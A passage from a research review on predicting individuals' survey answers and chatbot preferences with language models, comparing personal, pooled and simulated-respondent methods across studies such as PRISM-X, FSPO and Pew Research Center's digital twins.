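| GPT-4o without personal data | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o with demographics | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o with 200 statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama with 200 statements, untrained | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| Most common answer among similar respondents | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama with 200 statements, trained | 74.7 | 60.6 |

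Giving GPT-4o 200 statements raised its accuracy on the broad version by 8.7 points, but it was still less accurate than predicting the most common answer. The first 50 statements accounted for 5.8 of those points and the next 150 for 2.9. On the fine version, GPT-4o was more accurate with demographics than with 200 statements, so it evidently did not use the longer record well.

Training made a much bigger difference. Jiang and colleagues trained the Llama model to use some of a person's statements to choose her statement on another question. This raised its accuracy on the broad version by 20.4 points. About half of this gain only brought it up to the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, which it could have reached by learning what most people say. The remaining 9.8 points must come from information about the respondent.

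Demographics can explain only part of those 9.8 points. In smaller training runs, a model trained to predict from demographic details reached 67.4 per cent on the broad version, 2.5 points more than choosing the most common answer would, while a model trained to predict from people's statements reached 73.5 per cent. The statements contain a good deal of information about a person that demographics don't, but an untrained model may not be able to extract it.

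The last rule in the table performs nearly as well as the trained model, scoring about one point lower. For each test respondent, it searches the whole training pool for the people who share the most answers with that respondent and predicts their most common answer to the new question. When the rule could search only 1,600 people, its score fell to 70.4 per cent on the broad version, so the language model may need fewer respondents to do as well. The comparison is not exact, because Jiang and colleagues drew a new sample of respondents for each question when they trained the model.

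A language model can attempt a question that nobody has answered yet, whereas the similarity rule needs other people's answers. This experiment doesn't test that ability, because the training data included other people's answers to all 253 questions. The 74.7 per cent result is therefore evidence only about predicting new people's answers to questions that others have already answered.

*ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve predictions on the same survey without training. A language model rewrites up to 232 of a respondent's answers as her life story. It then reads the story three times, focusing in turn on her reasoning, emotions and habits, and proposes an answer each time. In a final prompt, the model weighs the three proposals and their justifications.

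Du and colleagues report that giving the model a story based on a person's earlier answers was over 10 per cent more accurate than retrieval, which gives the model only the answers that seem relevant to the question. Accuracy also rose as they included more of the person's answers. The story contains no new facts about the person, so the comparison suggests that how a record is presented affects how well a model can use it. But both methods use the same person's answers, and beating retrieval doesn't show that a method predicts better than always guessing the most common answer.

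### Answers given later

In the World Values Survey tests, models predict a person's hidden answers from their other answers in the same survey. People change their minds, so predicting answers from a later year should be harder. Jia and colleagues tested this with a panel of Dutch respondents who answer questionnaires repeatedly. Some of the questions recur in regular modules on subjects such as health, religion and politics, while others belong to one-off surveys.

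Jia and colleagues set two prediction tasks, each with 500 people. The first used answers to one-off surveys from before 2023 to predict answers to the regular modules in 2023, about 266 per person. The second used earlier answers to the regular modules to predict answers to one-off surveys from 2023 and 2024, about 61 per person. The model therefore never saw a respondent's earlier answer to the same recurring question. It couldn't simply copy that answer, but it also lacked what would probably be the best available predictor.

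The table shows how often GPT-5.4's answer matched the respondent's, as a percentage. The profile is a summary of the respondent's earlier answers, up to 1,500 words long, which GPT-5.4 wrote beforehand.

| Information about the respondent | Regular modules | One-off surveys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 44.5 |
| 34 background details | 50.7 | 44.6 |
| Background and profile | 52.1 | 45.5 |
| Background, profile and the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1 | 45.2 |

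Personal data added 5.3 points on the regular modules and at most one point on the one-off surveys. Background details alone, without any earlier answers, produced more than half of the 5.3-point gain. Replacing the language model made little difference. With the same full information, Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.4 per cent on the regular modules and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51.0.

Jia and colleagues did not include the most common answer as a baseline. Their results therefore show that personal data helped the language model, but not that the model predicts respondents' answers better than a rule that gives everyone the most common answer. On the World Values Survey, personal data improved GPT-4o's predictions, but they still did not beat this rule.

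### Where personal data help most

Jia and colleagues found that models predict best on questions where people largely agree and for respondents who usually give common answers. Guessing the most common answer also works well in these cases, so high accuracy there isn't evidence that the personal data helped. The relevant measure is how much more accurate the model is than that guess.

By that measure, personal data help most when a person's earlier judgements are closely related to the new one. The kidney study is an extreme case, because each respondent's forty decisions all concerned the same three patient attributes. The language model's better results on policy questions in Ahn and colleagues' analysis fit this pattern, and so does the gain on regular modules in the Dutch panel. Many of those modules cover stable circumstances and values, while one-off surveys are often about a narrow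 topic absent from the person's record.

Information about a person also helps more when the model has learned from other people how answers go together. The untrained Llama model had the same 200 statements as the trained one but did worse than guessing the most common answer. Ahn and colleagues' ridge regressions, which also learned from other people's answers, outperformed the language models. But training does not always help, since fine-tuning weakened the individual signal in the same analysis. Jiang and colleagues trained their model on the task it would face, with many of a person's statements in every example, which may be why their training worked.

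### Why the scores don't fit on one scale

The next table compares the four studies with comparable details. Gains are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the language model did worse than the comparison. The figures for He and colleagues are averages over all their configurations, and those for Chen and colleagues are for their best model on each survey.

| Study | Judgement | Personal data in the prompt | Test judgements per person | Gain over the same model without personal data | Gain over a rule without a language model |
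|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, General Social Survey | Social attitudes | Demographics | Usually 1 | Not reported | −3.3 (regression) |
| Chen and colleagues, World Values Survey | Values | Demographics | Usually 1 | Not reported | −11.1 (lookup table) |
| He and colleagues, harmlessness | Pairs of chatbot replies | 1 to 8 judgements | 60 | 2.8 | −1.9 (person's usual label) |
| He and colleagues, helpfulness | Pairs of chatbot replies | 1 to 8 judgements | 60 | 1.4 | 4.2 (person's usual label) |
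| Jia and colleagues, regular modules | Later survey answers | Background, profile and relevant answers | About 266 | 5.3 | Not reported |
| Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Broad value statements | 200 statements | 117 | 8.7 | −1.5 (most common answer) |
| Jiang and colleagues, trained Llama | Broad value statements | 200 statements | 117 | Not reported | 9.8 (most common answer) |

The raw accuracies behind these gains are even less comparable. GPT-4o scored 63.5 per cent on the broad version of the World Values Survey questions and 35.6 per cent on the fine version, with the same people and the same number of statements. The second score is lower because the fine version has more answers to choose from. Chen and colleagues' 27.7 per cent comes from the same survey, but mostly from questions with ten-point scales.

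Subtracting a baseline removes some of this problem, but the studies subtract different baselines. A person's usual label already contains personal information, so it is a stricter baseline than the most common answer across everyone. The trained Llama model's gain would shrink from 9.8 points to one if its baseline were the similar respondents instead of the most common answer.

A common scale would need the most common answer and a retest ceiling for every study, so that each score could be expressed as a share of the distance between them. Park and colleagues' data allow this, but none of the four studies in the table asked people the same questions again soon afterwards. The 48 per cent reported by He and colleagues might be close to the best possible score if annotators often change their minds about which reply is more harmless, or far below it if they don't.

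Differences of a point or two between studies can also come from details unrelated to the person. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about a tenth of the Claude models' predictions on the General Social Survey changed. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 58.7 to 60.6 per cent, a larger improvement than He and colleagues got on helpfulness from using annotators' own examples.

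## How do simulated respondents differ from the people they stand for?

The language models in these studies predicted real people only moderately well, and researchers use the same kinds of model to simulate respondents. A personal model tested on simulated respondents has to learn the language model's answers, including its mistakes. Random mistakes would only make the test harder, but many of the mistakes researchers have found are systematic, and several of those would make it easier.

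Unlike PRISM-X, the studies that measured these differences did not test personal models on both simulated and real people, so we can only infer how the differences would affect such a test.

### Three ways to build a simulated respondent

The simplest method is a persona prompt. The researcher describes someone in a few sentences, adds a question with its answer options, and has the language model answer as that person. The researcher repeats this for every question and every persona. Some researchers record a single reply each time. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) instead read the probability of each option from two of their three models and drew an answer from those probabilities.

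Small choices in this procedure affect the answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had language models answer 68 questions about work, either all at once or one questionnaire at a time. For the five models they compared, splitting up the questions shifted the scores by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, even with the same personas.

A digital twin starts from one real person's records. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, describe the megastudy whose data Ahn and colleagues later reanalysed. It built and tested its twins as follows:

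1. Participants answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and decisions, which took nearly two and a half hours on average.
2. The researchers put each person's complete record, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for GPT-4.1.
3. The same people took part in new studies. The researchers converted each person's questionnaire to text, including any randomised wording, and removed the answers.
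4. GPT-4.1 filled in the questionnaire as that person.
5. The researchers compared each twin's answers with its owner's.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used a more elaborate version in a test published in September 2026. Each twin's prompt contained a panel member's background and voting history, plus 71 variables from a political survey the person had completed in 2025. GPT-5.1 added a short commentary, written as if by a social scientist, on what the record implied about the person. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the questions one at a time, with its earlier answers added to the prompt to keep its responses consistent.

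The third method describes no person at all. In *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models. The benchmark has 10,402 prompts with eight chatbot responses each, and user $i$ prefers whichever response has the highest score:

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \,\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

$\mathrm{RM}_b$ is the score from reward model $b$, and $w_b^i$ is the weight that user $i$ gives it. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how unequal the weights are. With a very small $\alpha$, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, while with a large $\alpha$ every user weights the models almost equally.

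Zollo and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$ in their experiments, which makes the expected sum of a user's squared weights $(1+\alpha)/(1+10\alpha) = 0.70$. Two reward models drawn at random in proportion to a user's weights would therefore be the same one 70 per cent of the time, on average. Most of these users are close to copies of a single reward model.

This construction probably makes the users easier to learn than people. Nine numbers determine a user completely, since the tenth weight follows from the others, and a user always ranks the same responses in the same order. P-DPO also represents a person as a weighted mix of shared components, so the assumptions behind methods of that kind are roughly right for these users. Nobody knows whether those assumptions fit people equally well. Zollo and colleagues offer their users as a challenging environment for developing methods and do not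 claim that the users closely resemble humans.

### How closely twins match their owners

The megastudy ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people, most of whom took part in several. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. The table compares twins that had the full record with simpler alternatives.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
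|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with an empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation is computed across people for each outcome and then averaged. (It is above zero for the empty persona because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

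Building twins from the full record instead of 14 demographic details did not significantly improve accuracy, but it did help to put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of two people of similar background who rate themselves 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3. Twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5, which are still one point off but show which person gave the higher rating.

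These figures limit what success with twins can show, because a personal model that predicted every twin's answers perfectly would correlate with the real people's answers at only about 0.20 on these outcomes.

The language model is only part of the cause. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model for each outcome, using the same records and real answers from up to 650 people. For people outside the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual answers stayed below 0.29. The records evidently contain limited information about these outcomes, and people's inconsistency lowers the correlation further. Changing the twins' configuration made little difference, and the best one reached a correlation of only 0.232.

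Peng and colleagues identify five distortions in the twins' answers. The answers differ too little from twin to twin, follow demographic stereotypes, represent some groups worse than others, lean towards certain ideological positions, and are more rational than people's answers.

### Answers that are too alike

The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Although each twin was given more than 500 of a person's answers, its own answers were on average closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information (17.5 per cent of the scale away) than to that person's (25 per cent away).

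In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report a similarly poor result for the Pew twins. They repeated three surveys from January, March and April 2026 with twins of 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 respondents. They compared the share of twins choosing each answer with the share of people choosing it, and found an average error of 12 percentage points. This comparison measures how well the twins represent a population, not whether each twin matches the person it simulates.

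Part of the error came from answers that hardly any twin gave. Pew Research Center found that the twins left at least one option unused on 47 per cent of questions, while real respondents used every option on every question. For example, 5 per cent of people said they slept four hours or less a night, but no twin gave that answer. When asked how often they had trouble falling asleep, about 98 per cent of the twins answered "some days" or "rarely", compared with 69 per cent of people.

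The twins mostly avoided the ends of scales, though not on every question. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found the same tendency in personas without survey records. They compared 263 Lithuanian employees with simulations by 37 language models, which received eleven background details about each person. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers across questions was 1.19 scale points for the employees and 0.79 for the simulations.

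Simulating each user with a mix of reward models avoids some of this uniformity. Zollo and colleagues compared 1,000 such users with a baseline in which one reward model scored the responses for 1,000 written personas. By their measures, the personas' preferences were about half as diverse. One response won a majority of votes on almost 90 per cent of prompts among the personas, compared with about half of prompts among the mixed users. At least five of the eight responses received votes on roughly 30 per cent of prompts among the personas and 60 per cent among the mixed users. Prompting a language model directly with the personas might do better than this baseline.

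Diverse simulated users are not necessarily realistic. Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users' answers with American opinion surveys, and the distributions scored 0.839 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. This score compares populations. It can't show how well a simulated user reproduces an individual's choices, because none of the simulated users represents a particular person.

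Because simulated respondents vary less than real people, both personal and pooled models are likely to predict them more accurately, which leaves less room for a gain from personalisation, as with uncontested items.

The other likely effect is that researchers miss a personal model's failures on unusual people. Suppose a model is right 85 per cent of the time for nine people in ten, but 40 per cent of the time for the tenth, whose views are uncommon. Its accuracy on real people is 80.5 per cent. If the simulation contains nobody like the tenth person, its measured accuracy is 85 per cent. In He and colleagues' study, people who often disagreed with others were harder to predict.

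### Groups reduced to stereotypes

The answers of the megastudy's twins were closer to those based on demographics alone than to anything else Peng and colleagues compared them with. These two sets of answers differed by an average of 13 per cent of the scale, about half the distance between the twins' answers and those of the real people. Most of the record therefore had little influence on the twins' answers.

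Pew Research Center's twins sometimes gave stereotyped answers. Pew reports that 97 per cent of Hispanic twins were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42 per cent of Hispanic adults. Among everyone else, the figures were 22 per cent for the twins and 25 per cent for the real people. Among Democrats and people leaning Democratic, 86 per cent of the twins thought it bad for the country that some people are billionaires, compared with 45 per cent of the real people.

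A personal model could easily exploit such answers. A model that simply predicted interest in the World Cup for every Hispanic respondent would be right for 97 per cent of the Hispanic twins but 42 per cent of the Hispanic adults. Its accuracy on the twins would suggest that it had learned about individual interests, when it had only learned to use ethnicity. Shuffling its predictions among respondents of the same ethnicity, age and politics would reveal this, because its accuracy would not fall.

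The evidence on stereotyping is not all in one direction. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail of a persona at a time and measured how far the answers moved, in standard deviations of the human answers:

| Detail changed | Average shift in simulated answers | Average difference between the real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial role | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | No significant difference |

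On average, these models did not exaggerate the differences between groups, although the human figure for education is uncertain because only 15 respondents had no more than secondary education. But Bang and colleagues found strong exaggeration in American political surveys, where party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation among personas as among people. Stereotyping may be worse for politics than for attitudes to work, but different prompts and countries could also explain the contrast.

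Simulations are also less accurate for some groups than for others. In Pew's test, the average error was 11.9 points for college graduates, 15.1 for Black adults and 16.1 for Republicans and people who lean Republican. The megastudy's twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. A personal model could appear to serve all of these groups equally well in simulation because the simulated respondents represent some of them poorly.

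### Opinions that fit together too well

People often hold combinations of opinions that don't fit any one ideology. Someone may want strict climate policy and lower taxes, or support a party but disagree with it about guns. Political scientists have long found that most citizens form their views largely issue by issue, and that consistent ideology is found mainly among people who follow politics closely.

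Bang and colleagues tested whether personas reproduce this pattern by giving Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three American surveys. They also tested GPT-6.1-Sol on one of the three. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the personas as among the real respondents. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest ratio, so the problem does not seem to disappear in stronger models. However, it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more coherent.

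The Lithuanian data show something similar outside politics. The questionnaires contained scales for related but distinct attitudes, such as different aspects of engagement at work. A third of the pairs of scales failed a standard criterion for measuring different things when humans answered, compared with an average of two thirds in the simulations.

Correlated opinions should make a respondent much easier to learn, because each answer gives away more about the others. A simple model shows how much. Suppose all of a respondent's deviations from the item means correlate with one another at $r$, and a personal model predicts the next deviation from the average of $m$ earlier ones. The share of variance it can explain is

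$$R^2 = \frac{m r^2}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0.1 for people, a value of 0.2 or 0.4 for simulated respondents would be within the range of exaggeration that Bang and colleagues found.

| Earlier judgements | People, $r = 0.1$ | Simulated, $r = 0.2$ | Simulated, $r = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 11% | 31% |
| 20 | 7% | 17% | 37% |
| 100 | 9% | 19% | 39% |

With one earlier judgement, the model would explain 16 per cent of the variance for simulated respondents with $r = 0.4$. For people with $r = 0.1$, it could not explain more than 10 per cent, however many judgements it had. Real opinions do not all correlate equally, and a better model would give more weight to related items, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how a method could appear to need only a few judgements when tested on simulated respondents, yet fail with a hundred from a real person.

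### Too little noise or too much

Less noise would also make simulated respondents easier to learn, because it raises the retest ceiling. Whether they are less noisy than people depends on the language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 of their language models answer twenty times as the same 30 people. The median reliability was 0.87, compared with a published human figure of 0.78. Of the 31 models, 23 matched or exceeded the human figure, but the least consistent reached only 0.52.

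Bang and colleagues found a similar contrast between two models playing demographic personas. In a survey that people had answered twice, ten days apart, Gemma's personas were 98 per cent as reliable as the humans, and Qwen's were 52 per cent as reliable. Researchers therefore can't assume that simulated respondents are consistent, and should measure their retest ceiling separately.

Some common remedies for overly coherent opinions make answers noisier. Researchers may raise the language model's *temperature*, which makes its output more random, instruct the model to hold mixed views, or give each persona a life story. Noise lowers the correlation between recorded answers even if the underlying opinions stay the same. If two underlying opinions correlate at 0.4 and each has a retest reliability of 0.5, the recorded answers correlate at $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$.

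To expose this, Bang and colleagues made the personas answer more consistently by increasing the probability of each persona's most likely answers. They call this sharpening. The table shows results for Qwen on the ten-day survey. The correlation error measures how much the correlations between answers differ from those in a human sample.

| Respondents | Correlation error | Reliability as a share of the human level |
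|---|---|---|
| Another sample of people | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Seven existing methods | 1.46–1.87 | 0.33–0.59 |
| Four existing types of persona, sharpened | 2.24–2.54 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | 1.68 | 0.95 |

The existing methods came fairly close to human correlations only while their answers were unreliable. Once the personas answered consistently, the excess correlation returned.

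Bang and colleagues' own method gives each persona lasting differences from others in the same party. A random draw decides how closely the persona follows politics, how important six values are to it, and on which issues it departs from its party. Personas that follow politics less closely depart more often. A calibration step then adjusts the answers to match the results of a human survey, both overall and within each party. When the simulated answers were nearly as reliable as human ones, the method had a lower correlation error than existing methods in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. With GPT-6.1-Sol, whose answers could not be sharpened, its error was lower than theirs under one form of calibration and higher under the other.

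Testing a personal model on the noisy personas would probably pose a different problem from testing it on the coherent ones, because some of its errors would come from randomness the researcher had added. Real respondents crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1 per cent of repeated answers, compared with 14.9 to 18.1 per cent for Qwen's personas under the existing methods. If every answer were equally unstable, a model that always predicted the respondent's usual side would be right about 96 per cent of the time for real people, but only 90 per cent for the noisiest personas.

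The improved personas match a population's correlations and overall answers, but they still aren't substitutes for individuals. Each persona disagrees with its party on issues picked at random, and the real person with the same background may disagree on other issues.

### Errors that respondents share

Some errors affect nearly all twins in the same way. In the megastudy, twins were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and were more likely to say that people can be trusted. They also tended to answer perfectly when a question had a correct answer, regardless of what their counterparts knew.

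The simulated twins reproduced textbook examples of irrational behaviour better than everyday ones. For example, people often stay with whichever option is preselected. The twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known experiment but did not show it in a new one. The language model had probably encountered the published result in training.

Simulated opinions can also be out of date. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), approval of President Trump among American adults fell from 37 per cent in January 2026 to 34 per cent in April, while approval among their twins was 46 per cent both times. The error was mostly in the twins of Republicans and people leaning Republican. In April, 88 per cent of these twins approved, compared with 69 per cent of the people they stood for.

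Errors like these need not lower a personal model's score on simulated respondents. If every twin overrates algorithmic hiring by the same amount, the model learns the inflated average from the training answers, and the test answers are inflated in the same way. A time-ordered split is also likely to be too easy if the simulated respondents' opinions do not respond to events, because the model's earlier data stay valid. A real Republican may have changed her mind since January.

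### Why realistic averages are not enough

A simulation can look plausible on many summary measures without producing believable individuals. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five such measures, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between them, into one score. The best language model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the 100 employees it simulated scored 0.89. A purely statistical generator, fitted to other employees' answers, scored 0.82.

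The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell simulated respondents from real ones. Its score was the probability that it rated a random simulated respondent as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The median score across the language models was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97. The classifier could not tell real respondents from those produced by statistical generators fitted to the whole human sample, so the language models' answers must have recognisable patterns of their own.

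If a simple classifier can tell simulated respondents from real ones, a flexible personal model trained on both probably can too. It could then learn different patterns for each group, and get better at predicting the simulated respondents without getting any better at predicting real people.

Another of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's tests comes closer to measuring how much accuracy is lost by learning from simulated answers. They used regression to predict employees' self-rated performance from their engagement and attitudes to change. A regression fitted to real answers explained 28 per cent of the variance in other real employees' ratings, but regressions fitted to simulated answers did worse on average than predicting the mean performance score for everyone. Simulations from four of the 37 language models worked as well as the human data, but the model with the highest overall similarity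 score was not among those four.

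## Does success on simulated respondents carry over to real people?

How much these differences matter depends on what a researcher wants to claim. When a paper reports that a personal model does well on simulated users, readers may take it to mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

- *Recovery*: the method finds preferences that someone built into the simulation.
- *Ranking*: the method also beats its rivals on real people.
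- *Accuracy*: the method predicts real people as well as it predicts simulated ones.

Simulated respondents are enough to test whether a personal model can recover a respondent's preferences. The researcher has to know the preferences built into the respondents, test the model on judgements held back from training, and show that a pooled model does worse. Li and colleagues' test with simulated workers who always preferred the shorter summary meets these conditions.

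Testing the ranking claim requires scoring at least two methods on both simulated and real respondents. The most important comparison is with a pooled model trained on the same data. Testing the accuracy claim requires real judgements on comparable items, a baseline and a retest ceiling.

Suppose a personal model predicts 90 per cent of simulated judgements and a pooled model 75 per cent, while on real people they predict 66 and 63 per cent. The personal model is still better on real people, but the accuracy measured in simulation does not carry over. Someone who saw only the simulated results would also expect personal data to add fifteen percentage points instead of three.

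### PRISM-X: the human experiment

PRISM-X tests the ranking claim on the same people whose preferences trained the personal model. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to compare four models:

- The *base model* was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as its developer released it.
- The *pooled model* was the base model after ordinary DPO training on all PRISM participants' preferences.
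- The *personal model* was the base model after P-DPO training, with the participant's own vector.
- The *prompted model* received a description of the participant and had no extra training. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied its size and whether the description contained only demographic details or also a GPT-4o summary of the participant's earlier preferences.

Participants did not know which model was which. They completed four rounds, three on the same kinds of subject as in the original study and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening prompt and picked the best of the four replies. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

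| Measure | Personal | Pooled | Base | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best opening reply (%) | 31.8 | 28.5 | 22.0 | 17.7 |
| Estimated chance of ranking first after the conversation (%) | 31 | 30 | 22 | 17 |
| Rating compared with the base model (points) | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly payment compared with the base model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

Fine-tuning on human preferences clearly helped, but personal data added little. According to the rankings, participants would prefer the personal model to the pooled one in 51 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 53). The ratings differed significantly, but by only 1.5 points out of 100. For the opening reply, the difference was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054).

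Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may share most of their preferences about chatbots. The pooled model may also adapt to individuals indirectly, if participants returned to the subjects they had raised two years earlier. A change in preferences is a less likely explanation, because 92 per cent of participants agreed that their original description of how an AI should behave still matched what they wanted.

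Part of the fine-tuned models' advantage came from writing longer replies. Their opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. The personal model's advantage over the base model remained significant after adjusting for length, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. This is some evidence that the personal vectors captured more than a preference for long answers. A shuffle test would have tested this more directly, but none of the four models used another participant's vector.

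### PRISM-X: GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each participant. Its prompt contained the participant's demographic details, description of good AI behaviour and statement of values. In the *judging* condition, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the *conversing* condition, it received only the instructions for the round, held its own conversations with the four models, and ranked those. In a further condition, GPT-4o started from the participant's real opening prompt, and the results were similar to those of the conversing condition.

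The comparison covers 1,855 rounds by 497 participants. Kirk and colleagues used the simulated rankings to estimate each model's chance of ranking first, then compared these estimates with those from the human rankings. The correlation was 0.99 in the judging condition and 0.98 in the conversing condition.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each is based on only four models and mostly reflects the gap between the two fine-tuned models and the other two. The human estimates were 31, 30, 22 and 17 per cent. If a simulation matched the two lower estimates but gave both fine-tuned models 30.5 per cent, it would show no benefit from personal data, yet its results would correlate with the human estimates at 0.998. If it instead swapped the fine-tuned models' scores, the correlation would still be 0.99.

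Simply favouring longer answers would also produce nearly the right order, because the two fine-tuned models wrote the longest replies and the prompted model wrote the shortest. GPT-4o's rankings depended on length about as much as the participants' did.

Predictions of individual rankings were much worse. The next table shows how often each source identified the participant's favourite of the four models. It also gives Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

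| Source of the ranking | Favourite identified (%) | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, conversing | 32.3 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, judging | 40.1 | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8 | 0.57 |

Chance is a weak baseline here, because always guessing that the personal model was the favourite would be right in about 31 per cent of rounds, almost as often as GPT-4o was in the conversing condition. In the judging condition, GPT-4o beat that rule by about nine percentage points, so its guesses reflected some information about participants or their conversations.

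The last row compares participants' rankings with the ratings they gave in the same round, so it isn't a true retest ceiling. Participants would probably agree with themselves less after a few weeks. The row is also a harsh standard for the conversing condition, because a participant who held four new conversations might have ranked the models differently too.

### How poor individual judgements gave a good overall ranking

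The simulation could get the overall order right because many of its errors did not depend on which model it was judging. The clearest example is its bias towards the model in the first position. Participants ranked that model best in 24.1 per cent of rounds and the model in the last position best in 28.6 per cent. GPT-4o did so in 33.8 and 15.0 per cent of rounds when judging, and in 44.9 and 7.2 per cent when conversing.

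Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so every model benefited from the first position about equally often and the bias mostly cancelled out in the overall ranking. But the bias remained in individual judgements, so a personal model would have to predict judgements containing errors that carried no information about the participant.

The simulated conversations also covered different subjects from the human ones. GPT-4o more often raised general policy questions, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only humans raised topics such as abortion, Israel and Palestine, and events after GPT-4o's training data ended. The simulated conversations also varied less between users, especially on emotional wellbeing. A method could therefore do well in the simulation without being tested on many of the subjects people disagree about most.

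GPT-4o's way of talking was unlike the participants' too. Another language model scored users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

| Trait of the user's messages | Participants | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, informal language | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the chatbot as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Repeating details from the user's profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |

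These differences changed how the four models behaved. In human conversations, when either the participant or the model flattered the other more, the other flattered more in its next turn. In simulated conversations, the model became less flattering after the simulated user flattered it. Testing a chatbot on simulated users therefore partly tests behaviour that real users would not elicit.

### The order of the personal and pooled models

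Only the comparison between the personal and pooled models measures personalisation, and the two simulated conditions gave opposite results on it. The personal model came first in the conversing condition, as it had with the real participants, but the pooled model came first in the judging condition, even though that condition predicted individuals better.

This reversal is only weak evidence against simulated tests, because people's preference for the personal model was only 51 per cent. With one comparison in each of 1,855 rounds, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so even a perfect simulation, with the same true preference of 51 per cent, would put the pooled model ahead by chance about one time in five. For the same reason, the correct order in the conversing condition is only weak evidence for simulated tests.

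An 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 51 per cent from an even split would require nearly 20,000 independent comparisons. A better test of simulation would use two methods that people clearly tell apart and that differ mainly in how they use personal data.

An earlier result suggests that simulation can also exaggerate the benefit of personal data. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o choose on behalf of PRISM participants, it preferred P-DPO to ordinary DPO more than 60 per cent of the time. When participants in PRISM-X judged for themselves, they preferred P-DPO about 51 per cent of the time. The two studies also used different prompts and replies, which may account for part of the gap.

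### FSPO: 87 per cent in simulation, 70 per cent with people

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) puts a few of a user's earlier choices, usually eight, in the language model's prompt. Training across many synthetic users teaches the model to adapt to a new user from those few choices. The training data contain over a million synthetic preferences and no human ones.

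The paper's abstract gives win rates of 87 per cent with synthetic users and 70 per cent with real ones. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the user, or a judge standing in for the user, prefers the method's response to a rival's. The 87 per cent is an average over three tasks: film and book reviews, explanations for readers with different levels of education, and Roleplay, which consists of general questions from varied personas. The human study used only Roleplay. Its 70 per cent appears to be the average of 68.2 per cent against the base model and 72.3 per cent against a model fine-tuned on synthetic responses.

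The fairest comparison is between Roleplay win rates against the same base model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct:

| Method | Win rate with 1,500 synthetic users (%) | Win rate with 50 real users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with the user's earlier choices in its prompt | 63.2 | Not tested |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 67.3 | Not tested |
| Pooled preference training | 72.4 | Not tested |
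| FSPO | 82.6 | 68.2 |
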